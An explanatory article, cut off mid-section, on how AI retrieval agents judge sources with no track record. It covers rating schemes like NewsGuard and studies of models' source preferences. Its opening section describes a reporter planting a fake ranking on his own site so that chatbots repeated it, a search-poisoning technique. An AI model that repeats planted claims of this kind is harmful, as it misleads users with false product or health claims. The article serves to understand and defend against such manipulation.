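# How AI agents should judge the credibility of sources with no track record

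## Sources without a track record

AI chatbots and research assistants increasingly answer questions by searching the web, reading some of the results and writing a summary with links. A language model that works this way is a retrieval agent. Some of the pages it reads come from publishers with a known reputation, such as a national statistics office or a notorious hoax site. Others come from websites, authors and accounts whose past accuracy nobody has recorded. The agent still has to decide how much to trust them, often for a user who will never open the page.

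In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how agents handle such a page. He spent twenty minutes writing a post for his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters, cited a nonexistent 2026 championship in South Dakota, and ranked himself first with 7.5 hot dogs. Below himself he listed some invented reporters and some real ones, who had agreed to be included. Within a day, Germain wrote, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, reprinted part of Germain's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

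A careful reader had several reasons to doubt the ranking. The man who wrote it had put himself first and published it on his own site. A real championship leaves evidence elsewhere. When Major League Eating (2026) announced the results of the Coney Island contest in July, the press release included photographs, footage and a contact name. The South Dakota event had no organiser and no other coverage. The score itself would not have shown whether the event was real, since amateurs eat less than professionals (the winner at Coney Island ate 66 hot dogs).

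But a reader who looked only for contradictions would have found none. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. Nobody had asked the question before, so one page supplied nearly all the available evidence.

The chatbots' answers sometimes included a note that the post might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while, he wrote, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Any source can make such a claim about itself, so the added line should not have made the post more credible.

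How much credit Claude deserves is unclear. Gizmodo says it was either more discerning or slower to pick up the claims on Germain's site. A model that never searched, or whose search engine had not yet found the site, would also have given an answer free of those claims. Controlled tests with planted pages can better distinguish these explanations because the experimenter knows what each model has read.

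The trick worked a second time. Germain invented a ranking of traffic police by their hula-hoop skills, and Google repeated it when the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* typed in the query during their interview. A rival reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published a page naming herself the hot-dog champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. He guesses that his own BBC article helped him, because it repeated the false hot-dog ranking while debunking it. If he is right, the system counted an article that debunked the ranking as support for it.

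### From a question to an answer

The lag of one day suggests that the chatbots found Germain's page through live web search, although Schneier's title classifies the episode as poisoning of training data. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains that chatbots sometimes search the web and build a response from what they find. Germain therefore needed only to put a page where a search would find it, not to change any model.

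Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes how the model searches the web. The model first decides whether the request needs a search, which it does for current prices but not for established facts. It then writes a query, and a search service returns results, each with the page's address, title and content and the date the site was last updated. The model can then search again with a better query. A single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. Finally, the model writes an answer with citations, each including up to 150 characters of the cited text.

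Models differ a great deal in the first step, deciding whether to search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A user's exposure to unfamiliar pages therefore depends heavily on which model answers.

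Sources can be judged at several points in this loop, some of them before the model reads anything. Developers can restrict a search to a list of allowed domains (registered web addresses) or block particular ones. Neither method handles new sites well, because an allow list excludes every site that whoever compiled it has never heard of, and a block list admits every bad site that nobody has reported yet.

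The search engine's ranking then affects which sources the agent sees. Amani and colleagues found that each platform's engine strongly favours certain domains. Google also demotes or removes pages that it classes as spam, and Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that the company extended its written definition in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek, Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. Either way, the agent sees the remaining pages but not why they were kept.

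Once the results arrive, the model can weigh them itself, but the fields that Anthropic lists do not include who owns a site, how long the present owner has had it, or what anyone else thinks of it. An agent has to run more searches to find out. Newer versions of the tool also let Claude write code that filters the results for relevance before it reads them. This saves money, but if the question is about hair transplants, the code could easily remove a line at the foot of a page saying who paid for the page.

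Finally, a doubt about a source can get lost when the answer is written. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a research system in which an orchestrating agent hands out search tasks, reader agents extract information from the documents, an aggregator condenses their extracts into a short report for each task, and a writer combines those reports into the final text. The writer therefore works from summaries of extracts rather than from the documents. If a reader agent notices that the winner of a contest was also its only witness, the aggregator has to include that observation in its report, or it can't affect the answer.

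The user is one step further removed from the source than the agent is. When a chatbot states a claim, names the authority for it and describes the evidence in the same voice, it blurs the line between the source and the summary, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out. Amani and colleagues also found claims in chatbot answers that matched search results the answers never cited, which leaves the user with no source to judge.

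### Reliability, credibility and track record

A source is whoever or whatever a statement comes from, such as a website, publisher, author or account. A claim is a statement from a source that could be true or false. A source's reliability is how often its claims on a subject are true, whether or not anyone knows it. Its credibility is how much a particular judge should believe it, given the evidence that judge has. A scrupulous laboratory that opened last week may be very reliable, but a judge with little evidence of that would be right to give it very little credibility.

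A source's track record consists of past claims that someone has checked, which make it possible to estimate how often the source is wrong. A source that has published ten thousand articles still has no track record if nobody has checked them. Rating schemes such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which publish reliability scores for news outlets, do some of this checking, but they cover a limited set of domains, and a source that no such scheme covers is unrated.

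Agents may encounter more sources without a track record than people using ordinary search do. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines return more diverse domains than traditional ones. But Amani and colleagues saw agents favour popular web addresses when choosing what to cite.

### Four cases that look alike

An agent that has never encountered a site's name gets the same blank from its memory in at least four different situations.

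A source may have no track record because it is new. It might be a local newsroom in its first month, staffed by reporters who check what they print. It might also be a website that a company set up to host a made-up study of its own medical product (Germain told Scientific American that he had found AI answers drawing on a fake study of this kind). Neither site has a history to look up, so the agent has to judge each by what it is, who is behind it and whether other sources support its claims.

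The source may also be old but overlooked. A beekeepers' association might have posted careful hive counts for twenty years without anyone who rates websites noticing. A software firm's blog might be just as old and rank the firm's own product first in every comparison. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, drew on such a self-ranking in about 44% of cases. His own website is another example of an overlooked source, since it already existed when he published the new post. An overlooked source has already produced evidence of its credibility, so an agent could read the archive and check a sample of it.

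Anonymous and pseudonymous authors are harder to judge. Under Schneier's post, an unnamed commenter pasted what he said was an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which correctly described Germain's article as a deliberate fake. The comment may well be honest, and is useful if so, but nobody can confirm from the page that the exchange took place. A review that a clinic writes about itself while posing as a grateful patient looks much the same. Either author may have a long record under another name, but the agent cannot connect it to the text. If an author uses a stable pseudonym, the agent can at least connect the posts to each other.

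The remaining case is a site whose apparent track record belongs to someone else. An impersonator copies the name or look of an established publisher. A revived domain is an address that its first owner let lapse and a new owner now publishes on. Neither is always dishonest. A labelled parody imitates a newspaper without meaning to deceive, and a school may buy a defunct club's address and say so on the front page.

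Buying a defunct site's address to exploit its reputation is common enough to have its own entry in Google's spam policies. Google's examples include medical products sold on the former site of a medical charity and casino content on the former site of an elementary school. Practical Ecommerce explains that buyers want these addresses because they often keep the standing that old links earned them. Google also says it generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. This default is sensible for ordinary sites, but it is also what the buyer of a defunct charity's address hopes for. An agent that recognizes the charity's name is worse off here than one that doesn't, because it may trust the new content on the strength of the old site's reputation.

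### What kinds of credibility a newcomer can have

*Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) divides credibility into four kinds. It defines credibility roughly as "believability", a quality that people perceive and that does not reside in the object. The paper describes why people believe, whereas an agent has to decide what it should believe, but the four kinds are still a good list of the evidence that might be available. Fogg's later book *Persuasive Technology* gives a web example of each.

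| Kind | What it rests on | Fogg's web example | Can a newcomer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions about sources of that type | An address ending in .org | Yes, from the first day |
| Reputed | What third parties report | An award from a computer magazine | Rarely, unless it borrows someone's name |
| Surface | Simple inspection | A professional look | Yes, at almost no cost |
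| Experienced (later "earned") | First-hand use over time | A year of accurate information | No |

A new source can have presumed and surface credibility immediately, but these two kinds are also the easiest to fake. Anyone can register a .org address, and can now generate an attractive page with an "About us" section and a staff list. Surface credibility therefore means very little by itself. Presumed credibility has some value when it depends on belonging to a group that is hard to join, as with an address reserved for government bodies.

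Experienced credibility is by definition unavailable for a source with no track record. *Factors and Effects of Information Credibility* gives the example of an investment advice site, which a user can judge by following its advice and watching the returns, but not on the first visit. A retrieval agent is often in a worse position than a human reader, because every visit is its first unless someone has given it a memory that lasts between tasks.

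That leaves reputed credibility as the kind most worth looking for. A new site has no reputation, but the people behind it may have one, and an established institution may vouch for them somewhere the site does not control. Those ties do not guarantee accuracy, since Germain was a BBC reporter and every word of his post was a lie. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests how presumed and reputed credibility sway language models when sources conflict.

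### Two ways to be wrong

Tseng and Fogg also named the two mistakes that can be made in judging credibility. The gullibility error is believing a source that is not credible, and the incredulity error is rejecting one that is. They were writing about computer products, but the same mistakes are possible with unfamiliar websites.

An agent that trusts sources too easily harms its users first. Gizmodo repeats Germain's example of a cannabis brand that got AI to falsely describe its gummies as "free from side effects", and someone may take them because of that claim. Honest competitors are also harmed when a chatbot recommends a rival that ranked itself first.

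Wrongly distrusting a new source hurts the source, which loses readers, and the user, who misses information that perhaps nobody else had published. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes examples of the reasoning behind this error. The experimenters asked Llama, Meta's language model, to rate little-known domains. It rated one low because it could find no information that the site was reputable or well established. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates that site low, so the answer was right, but the same reasoning would give every new source a low rating. Llama rated another domain only medium because it appeared to be a local news site, although the human raters had rated it high.

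Distrust can also perpetuate itself. Tseng and Fogg observed that people who stop using a computer product give it no chance to regain their trust. Similarly, a new publication that agents never cite gets fewer of the readers and critics whose checking would give it a track record.

An agent could avoid gullibility entirely by rejecting every source, or incredulity by accepting every source, so a low rate of one error means little on its own. In practice, developers are mostly under pressure to reduce gullibility, because it leaves evidence. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, put questions about circulating falsehoods to several chatbots and published the false answers, and the OECD's incident monitor has an entry for Germain's hot dog case. When an agent passes over a good page, there is no false answer to screenshot, and the user does not know to complain. In 1999 Tseng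 and Fogg could find no outside group working to reduce errors of incredulity, and concluded that the people who build the systems would have to do it.

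## What media rating schemes measure and how far to trust them

The easiest way for an agent to check an unfamiliar news site is to look up its rating. NewsGuard, a US company founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, scores news sites from 0 to 100. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website founded by Dave Van Zandt, labels outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. Both publish detailed rules. These rules matter because a site can earn a good rating partly by telling the truth and partly by having a thorough "About us" page or a long history.

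### From criteria to a score

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria, worth 100 points in total. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this can make the scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. A site also gets full points for any criterion that does not apply to it.

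| Criterion | Points | Can a month-old site pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 | Yes, if the analyst finds none in the little there is to read |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Yes, on the same small sample |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 | Yes, by a special exception |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Yes |
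| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Yes |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Yes, from the first day |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Yes, from the first day |
| Says who is in charge | 5 | Yes, from the first day |
| Names its authors and gives contact or biographical details | 5 | Yes, from the first day |

Suppose a local newsroom in its first month reports accurately, writes sober headlines, labels its opinion pieces, and names its editor and gives an email address. It runs no advertisements, so it automatically gets the 7.5 points for advertising. It loses 7.5 points for not saying who owns it and 5 for signing every article "Staff", which leaves it with 87.5. NewsGuard calls anything from 75 to 99 "Generally Credible". The newsroom could fix both problems in an afternoon by naming its owner on the "About us" page and its writers in the bylines, and would then score 100.

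The exception for corrections expires. Normally a site must have published at least one correction a year, and a written corrections policy is neither necessary nor enough. A site less than a year old passes without any corrections if the analyst finds no clear falsehoods. After its first birthday, the same newsroom could lose 12.5 points for never having corrected anything, even if it had made no mistakes. (This is less silly than it sounds, since a newsroom that publishes daily for a year and finds no errors probably isn't looking.)

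A site that lies but is open about who runs it does worse. It loses 22 points for false content and another 18 for irresponsible reporting, because NewsGuard lists the first failure as a reason to fail the site on the second. It loses 12.5 more for leaving major falsehoods uncorrected. If it passes everything else, it scores 47.5, which is below 60, the line under which NewsGuard calls a site unreliable, but above the lowest band of 0 to 39.

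NewsGuard contacts publishers before it fails them on any criterion, and says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices as a result. This is good for readers, but it also lets a dishonest publisher find out exactly which disclosures to add, so the 25 points for transparency are weak evidence about a site that has reason to game them.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes a different calculation, in which lower numbers are better. A reviewer gives the outlet marks from 0 to 10 for failed fact-checks (40% of the total), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). In the scheme's example, marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 are weighted to give 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which is labelled "Mixed". A total of 0 is labelled "Very High", and anything else up to 1.9 is labelled "High".

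Media Bias/Fact Check bases 40% of its score, the biggest component, on failed fact-checks, which favours obscure outlets. It rarely does its own fact-checks and relies mainly on other organisations, which have little reason to look at a site few people read. An outlet with no failed fact-checks gets a perfect 0 on this component, so even with the worst possible marks on everything else, it would score 6.0, still "Mixed". Reviewers do look for undocumented misinformation themselves, promoting pseudoscience brings a mark of at least 5, and serious secrecy can lower the label by a level or two. But the minimum review is only ten headlines and five full stories. If one story in ten were false, five chosen at random would all be true 59% of the time.

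A second label, for credibility, instead favors older outlets with more traffic. An outlet can earn up to 4 points for factual reporting, 3 for political neutrality, 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years, and it needs at least 6 to be rated "High". Suppose the new local newsroom has now named its owner and reporters and earns "High" for factual reporting, worth 3 points. If its politics lean slightly left, it gets 2 more, and its total of 5 makes it "Medium". If it had the same content but were ten years old with a moderate audience, it would have 7 points and be "High".

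An agent using this scheme for little-known sites should therefore read the factual label rather than the credibility label, and find out whether any fact-checker has reviewed the site.

Neither scheme covers everything people consider when they judge a news site. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) identified eleven criteria that experts and ordinary readers used to judge news sites while researchers watched and interviewed them. NewsGuard's list covers seven of the eleven, more than any other list the study compared.

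### How well raters agree

If two schemes with different rules reach similar verdicts, that's some reassurance that they are measuring something real. The largest comparison is by Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They collected six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 domains in all:

- NewsGuard, with 8,178 domains.
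- A set that Lasser and others had compiled from existing lists of problematic sites, with 4,767.
- Media Bias/Fact Check, with 3,216.
- The Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites.
- Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts rate individual articles, with 283 domains freely available.
- Eight professional fact-checkers, who had said how much they trusted each of 60 sites.

The researchers rescaled each set of ratings to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and correlated every pair on the domains they shared. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agreed on which sites are better, although some pairs agreed far more than others.

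They agreed much less on how strictly to score sites. The fact-checkers put 80% of their sites below 0.60 and Ad Fontes Media only 29%, partly because they rated different sites. But scores for the same site can also differ widely. Common Dreams, a left-wing American outlet, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score for each domain. Most domains had ratings from only some of the six sources, so they used a machine-learning model to estimate the missing ones from how the ratings tend to go together, a step called imputation. Three of the sources had rated more than one quality, so there were sixteen columns of ratings. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that captures as much of the variation between domains as possible. This combination accounted for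 68% of that variation and became the combined score. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company's terms forbid including them.

On this scale Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News, a health conspiracy site, 0.00. That ordering is unsurprising, but the scores are less reliable for sites that few people have rated.

The fact-checkers rated only 60 domains, so the model supplied more than 11,000 other ratings. The researchers also produced several completed versions of the data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most. This doesn't affect the original correlations, but agreement in the completed data is not further evidence that the raters agree. In the researchers' simulations, the method recovered deliberately deleted ratings fairly well. Still, an agent that finds a domain in the combined list should check how many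 people actually rated it.

Scores derived from the Iffy index show what can go wrong with unrated sources. Iffy lists only bad sites, so the researchers gave every listed domain a 0 and all 10,132 others a 1, the best possible score. The site What Does It Mean got a 1 because it wasn't on the list, although the fact-checkers scored it 0.00 and Media Bias/Fact Check scored it 0.11.

The six sets are not fully independent either, because Iffy takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check's low ratings. The overlap grows when a combined score is averaged with other lists. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* averages dozens of lists to cover 24,118 domains with traffic from more than 100 countries. According to Science Feedback's technical appendix, the inputs include the combined score from Lin and colleagues, as well as Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, which that score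 already includes. Another input is a list of 6,246 research centres, all of which receive the top score on an assumption that may be reasonable, without anyone examining what they publish.

### Agreement criterion by criterion

Rating schemes can disagree on individual criteria in ways that cancel out in the total score. In *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022) compared NewsGuard with the Global Disinformation Index criterion by criterion. The researchers had rated Italian outlets for the index and held a NewsGuard licence, so they could see both sets of marks for the same 31 outlets.

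NewsGuard and the index gave the same overall verdict on 24 of the 31 outlets (77%), passing 20 and failing 4. NewsGuard passed the other 7 and the index failed them. Both schemes passed most outlets, so two raters who handed out passes at random, at the same rates, would still have agreed about 61% of the time.

The two schemes agreed mostly on content. Their marks matched for all 31 outlets on separating news from opinion, for 97% on deceptive headlines and for 94% on responsible reporting. They matched less often on correcting errors (52%), ownership and financing (32%), labelling advertisements (23%) and saying who is in charge (16%).

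This is odd, because whether a site names its owner seems much easier to judge than whether its reporting is responsible. Some of the disagreement arises because the two schemes' criteria only partly correspond, and the definitions for advertising were a weak match. Pratelli and Petrocchi also point out that they are computer scientists, that NewsGuard's analysts may have a different background, and that the sites may have changed between the two reviews. The schemes disagreed on most of the items that a new site can satisfy on its first day, so an agent should not treat one scheme's mark for transparency as a settled fact.

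The researchers ultimately wanted to automate ratings for the many small outlets that nobody has time to review, and the content criteria look like the better place to start.

### Agreement is not accuracy

None of this shows that highly rated sites publish fewer false statements. A rating is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, but raters can agree closely on ratings that measure something else. If every scheme gave points for a professional tone and a named editor, their scores would correlate even if neither had anything to do with accuracy. Lin and colleagues write that the agreement suggests the differences between sites "may be veridical", and that a bias common to all the raters would remain in the combined score.

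Ratings can be compared with fact-checks of individual articles, but simply counting the pages that fail would be misleading. Science Feedback has six databases of web pages that fact-checkers and others have assessed, the largest with 39,243 entries. It uses them as another input to its scores, not as a test of the other ratings, and its account of the data explains the problem with a simple count. The BBC appears more than 100 times because it publishes an enormous amount, many people scrutinise it, and its guests sometimes say false things on air. Counting bad pages would make it look worse than a hoax site with few readers.

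To adjust for how much a site publishes and how closely people check it, Science Feedback divides each site's total by its monthly traffic, which is a crude proxy for both. It also drops sites with fewer than five assessed pages, which leaves 1,571 domains. The dropped sites are the obscure ones, for which an agent would find a credibility test most useful.

A better test would draw articles at random from sites with high, middling and low ratings, and have people check the claims without knowing where each article came from. It would be expensive and would have to include small sites. Lin and colleagues compared ratings only with other ratings, and so did Pratelli and Petrocchi. The schemes probably do separate the best sites from the worst, since they record documented falsehoods, among other things, and NewsGuard gives those the most weight. There is much less reason to believe that a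 site with 100 points is more accurate than one with 92.5, since the second site could have lost those points just for not naming its owner.

### Small sites, old scores and mixed content

NewsGuard says its *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, including podcasts and television, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. That figure may well be right, but an agent's search results are not limited to popular news. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) tried to rate the links in about 6.2 million posts on the social network Bluesky. NewsGuard had scores for 16% of those posts, and Media Bias/Fact Check had political ratings for 13.6%. Many of the other links presumably led to things that agents often read but no news rater would consider, such as shops, videos and personal pages.

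NewsGuard's coverage is also thinner outside the United States. The most thorough audit of its database, *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025), found that coverage and ratings had been fairly stable since 2022, particularly in the US, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. But the audit included only nine countries, all in western Europe, North America and Australasia, and according to an online summary of the paper, 76% of the rated sources are American. Even in Italy, three of the 34 outlets that Pratelli and Petrocchi had picked in earlier work to represent the national market had no NewsGuard score.

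Ratings can also be out of date. NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average, according to the same summary, and scores changed about every 570 days. The company says it also watches for changes of ownership between reviews. If it misses one, whoever buys a lapsed domain could benefit from the previous owner's score for months. Media Bias/Fact Check changed its method in January 2025 and applies the new one as it reviews each outlet, so its labels for two outlets may be based on different methods.

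A small change in a score can have large effects if an agent uses a cutoff. Researchers often call any site with fewer than 60 points untrustworthy. When the German tabloid Bild fell below 60, the share of untrustworthy links posted by politicians of the AfD, a German far-right party, roughly doubled in one analysis, though their behaviour had hardly changed. Lühring and colleagues warn against sorting sites into only trustworthy and untrustworthy. An agent with access to the full score should use it, along with the marks for each criterion and the date of the review.

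The most basic limit is that a rating applies to a whole domain, while the agent has to judge one page. Low-quality sites often republish accurate stories from the Associated Press. Good sites also publish weak material. Reviewers in a 2026 study judged several pages untrustworthy on Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, and all of them were opinion pieces by members of the public. Platforms such as WordPress and Medium host so many unrelated authors that a score for the whole domain would be meaningless. Lin and colleagues left them out of their analysis, and NewsGuard describes platforms without scoring them.

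### The dispute over political bias

According to InfluenceWatch, conservative critics say that NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers and marks down outlets on the right. NewsGuard denies this, saying that its criteria concern journalistic practice, that outlets across the political spectrum score highly, and that its analysts sign a pledge of nonpartisanship.

According to the audit's online summary, sources labeled right-leaning average 26.4 points and those labeled left-leaning average 60.6. Only a third of sources have a political label, and few of those are outside the US. The averages alone can't show whether the gap exists because the raters are biased, because right-leaning American sites are less careful, or both.

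Lühring and her colleagues favour the second explanation. In *NewsGuard* (2025), an article from her institute, the Complexity Science Hub, she says that the US media system "is flooded with right-wing sources" that tend not to follow professional editorial practices. Her team checked sites by hand in the US, Britain and Germany and found that the database included almost all news sites with substantial traffic, and that the few missing ones did not lean consistently to either side. This is decent evidence against bias in choosing which sites to rate. The evidence against bias in the scores themselves is weaker, because it relies on NewsGuard's own criteria and on agreement with other raters, who could share a bias. Jana Lasser, a member of the team, also co-wrote the study by Lin and colleagues and compiled one of its six sets of ratings, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

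Media Bias/Fact Check faces the same complaint. Its *About This Data* attributes the larger number of low ratings on the right to the sites that people submit, the growth of partisan disinformation networks and anti-science editorial positions. But its credibility label directly penalises outlets for their politics, giving 3 points to an outlet in the centre and 1 to an outlet clearly on the left or right, however accurate it is. Views on economics and social questions make up 70% of the bias score, on a scale designed mainly for American politics. InfluenceWatch's *Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC)* notes that the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, called the method "in no way scientific" in 2018. Media Bias/Fact Check now says that it does not claim its ratings are scientifically conclusive.

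In the United States, the argument has moved to the courts. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) reported in February that NewsGuard was suing the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Techdirt firmly sides with NewsGuard and presents the agency's actions as a response to complaints from Newsmax, a conservative news channel. By early October the dispute was before a federal appeals court in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that judges there questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm to the company from an FTC investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry.

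The court's decision could affect who is willing to buy the ratings, which is a risk for a developer who builds an agent around a single supplier. It won't show whether the ratings are accurate. Newsmax also scored poorly with the other raters that Lin and colleagues examined, from 0.00 to 0.50.

### Answering only from approved sources

A developer could avoid most of these judgements by limiting the agent to sources that somebody has already approved. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch ahead of Iceland's August referendum on reopening membership talks.

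A Google Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once using only about 670 articles that experts had written for the service, and once searching the open web with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites. Five paid reviewers, social science students with a background in European affairs, assessed 449 of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the answers from approved articles. The comparison is unfair because they could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but approved articles only as out of date. The 35% figure is informative by itself, though it mostly reflects one reviewer's opinion per answer. Reviewers flagged about 10% of individual citations.

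Limiting the model to the approved articles reduced the share of answers that addressed the question from 91.5% with web sources to 48.5%. When the articles had nothing relevant, the model usually reported this, which is much better than a confident guess. When the articles did cover the question, the answers were about as accurate as those from the web and more often nearly ready to publish.

Some of that loss arose because the collection's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, while many of the questions were about the politics of 2026. A maintained list of live websites would surely provide more answers, but it would still leave out any good source its keeper had never come across. It would also give the keeper a lot of editorial power, a position Einarsson and colleagues consider uncomfortable for a public body.

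A softer option is to give the model a list of trusted domains and ask it to prefer them. This barely worked in a separate test with the same 287 questions, where the list raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to 21%. Small changes in setup seemed to matter at least as much. The deployed system never cited RÚV, the national broadcaster, in 287 web answers. In the separate test, which collected citations in a different format a few days later, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

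A strict list therefore makes sense where a wrong answer would be harmful and "I don't know" is acceptable, such as for drug doses or voting rules. For general research it excludes too much. A reasonable compromise is to search approved sources first, go to the open web only when they have no answer, and check the results from the open web more closely. Even approved domains need some checking. The most-cited site in the Icelandic study was a fact-checking project that had supplied the list of trusted domains, and reviewers flagged 10% of the citations to it.

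### What "unrated" means

Intelligence services have long had a way to record that they know nothing about a source. The Admiralty code gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for sources whose reliability cannot be judged. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged.

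An agent could borrow two features of this code. First, the code rates the source and the claim separately. A first report from an unknown informant might be F6 in the morning and F1 by the evening if independent sources have confirmed it, so the report becomes usable even though the informant is still unknown. Second, the code distinguishes a source with a bad record (E) from one with no usable record (F). Unfortunately, F comes after E and looks like the bottom grade. A program that converts letters to numbers could easily treat it that way, and one that fills in missing ratings with zeros could make the same mistake. The coding of the Iffy index made the reverse mistake and turned missing ratings into perfect ones.

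How much an agent can infer from a missing rating depends on which sites the raters were trying to cover. NewsGuard chooses most sites by traffic and misses very few large ones in the US, Britain and Germany. An unrated site in one of those countries that presents itself as a major national newspaper is therefore suspicious, because it may be new, much smaller than it claims, or an imitation. A small-town paper, an outlet in Iceland or a beekeepers' association would probably be unrated whether it was good or bad, so a missing rating should hardly change the agent's opinion of it.

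The sources NewsGuard has added to its database are another reason not to treat unrated sites as bad. Between 2019 and 2024 the database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6, mainly because the new entries scored lower. Those figures imply that the added sources, all previously unrated, averaged about 60, close to NewsGuard's own dividing line. But NewsGuard looks for sites that are popular or that spread emerging falsehoods, so the sites it has never examined could be better or worse.

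## How language models treat sources they do not know

Even when nobody has rated a source, a retrieval agent sees its name and web address. These can change which claims end up in the answer, even if the model has never come across the source before. Researchers use the term "source preference" for a model's tendency to favour one source over another when their content is equally good. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

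### Invented sources and invented facts

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert tested 13 open-weight models from four families. To isolate the effect of a source's name, they made up both the sources and the facts, so that no model could have read about either. They took 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters, to produce an equally plausible rival version. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

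They invented sources of four types to put above the tables. Newspapers had names such as "The [town] Herald", with a fictional town, and government agencies had names such as the "Civil Registry" of a fictional place. Individuals had common American names, and social media users had random handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Each model had to pick the answer from table A or table B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, first without any sources and then with a source above each table. The preference for source x over source y is the difference:

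preference = P(answer A, when x is the source of A and y of B) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when table A is labeled with a civil registry and table B with a social media handle. Its preference for the registry is then +20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favor an option because of its position.

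All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of them preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

These sources were all invented, so the models had no information about, for example, how well an imaginary town's registry kept its records. They could judge each source only by the type its name suggested. A model's initial assessment of an unfamiliar source therefore isn't neutral, and it depends largely on the name the publisher chose.

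When the researchers added circulation figures to newspapers and follower counts to social media accounts, all the models also tended to favour the source with the larger number. Academic titles, age, gender and the style of a username had only weak effects.

A large following may be very weak evidence that an account is trustworthy. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and had a language model score three comments from each. The scores had almost no correlation with the commenters' upvotes (0.03) or with their karma, the platform's measure of standing (0.02). The scores are only one model's opinion of three comments per account, and a newspaper's paying readers may be choosier than Moltbook's voters. Still, an agent would need evidence that popularity correlates with accuracy before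 giving it much weight.

When two tables conflict and the model knows nothing about either source, "Can't be answered" is a good answer. The researchers included it as an option, but most models rarely chose it. Llama 3.1 8B gave it an average probability of 1.5% without sources and 1.8% with invented source names. Adding the names lowered the probability from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 20% to just under 10% for Gemma 3 27B. The invented names therefore made these two models more likely to give an answer, though they made Qwen2.5 14B less likely to do so.

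### Asking a model whom it trusts

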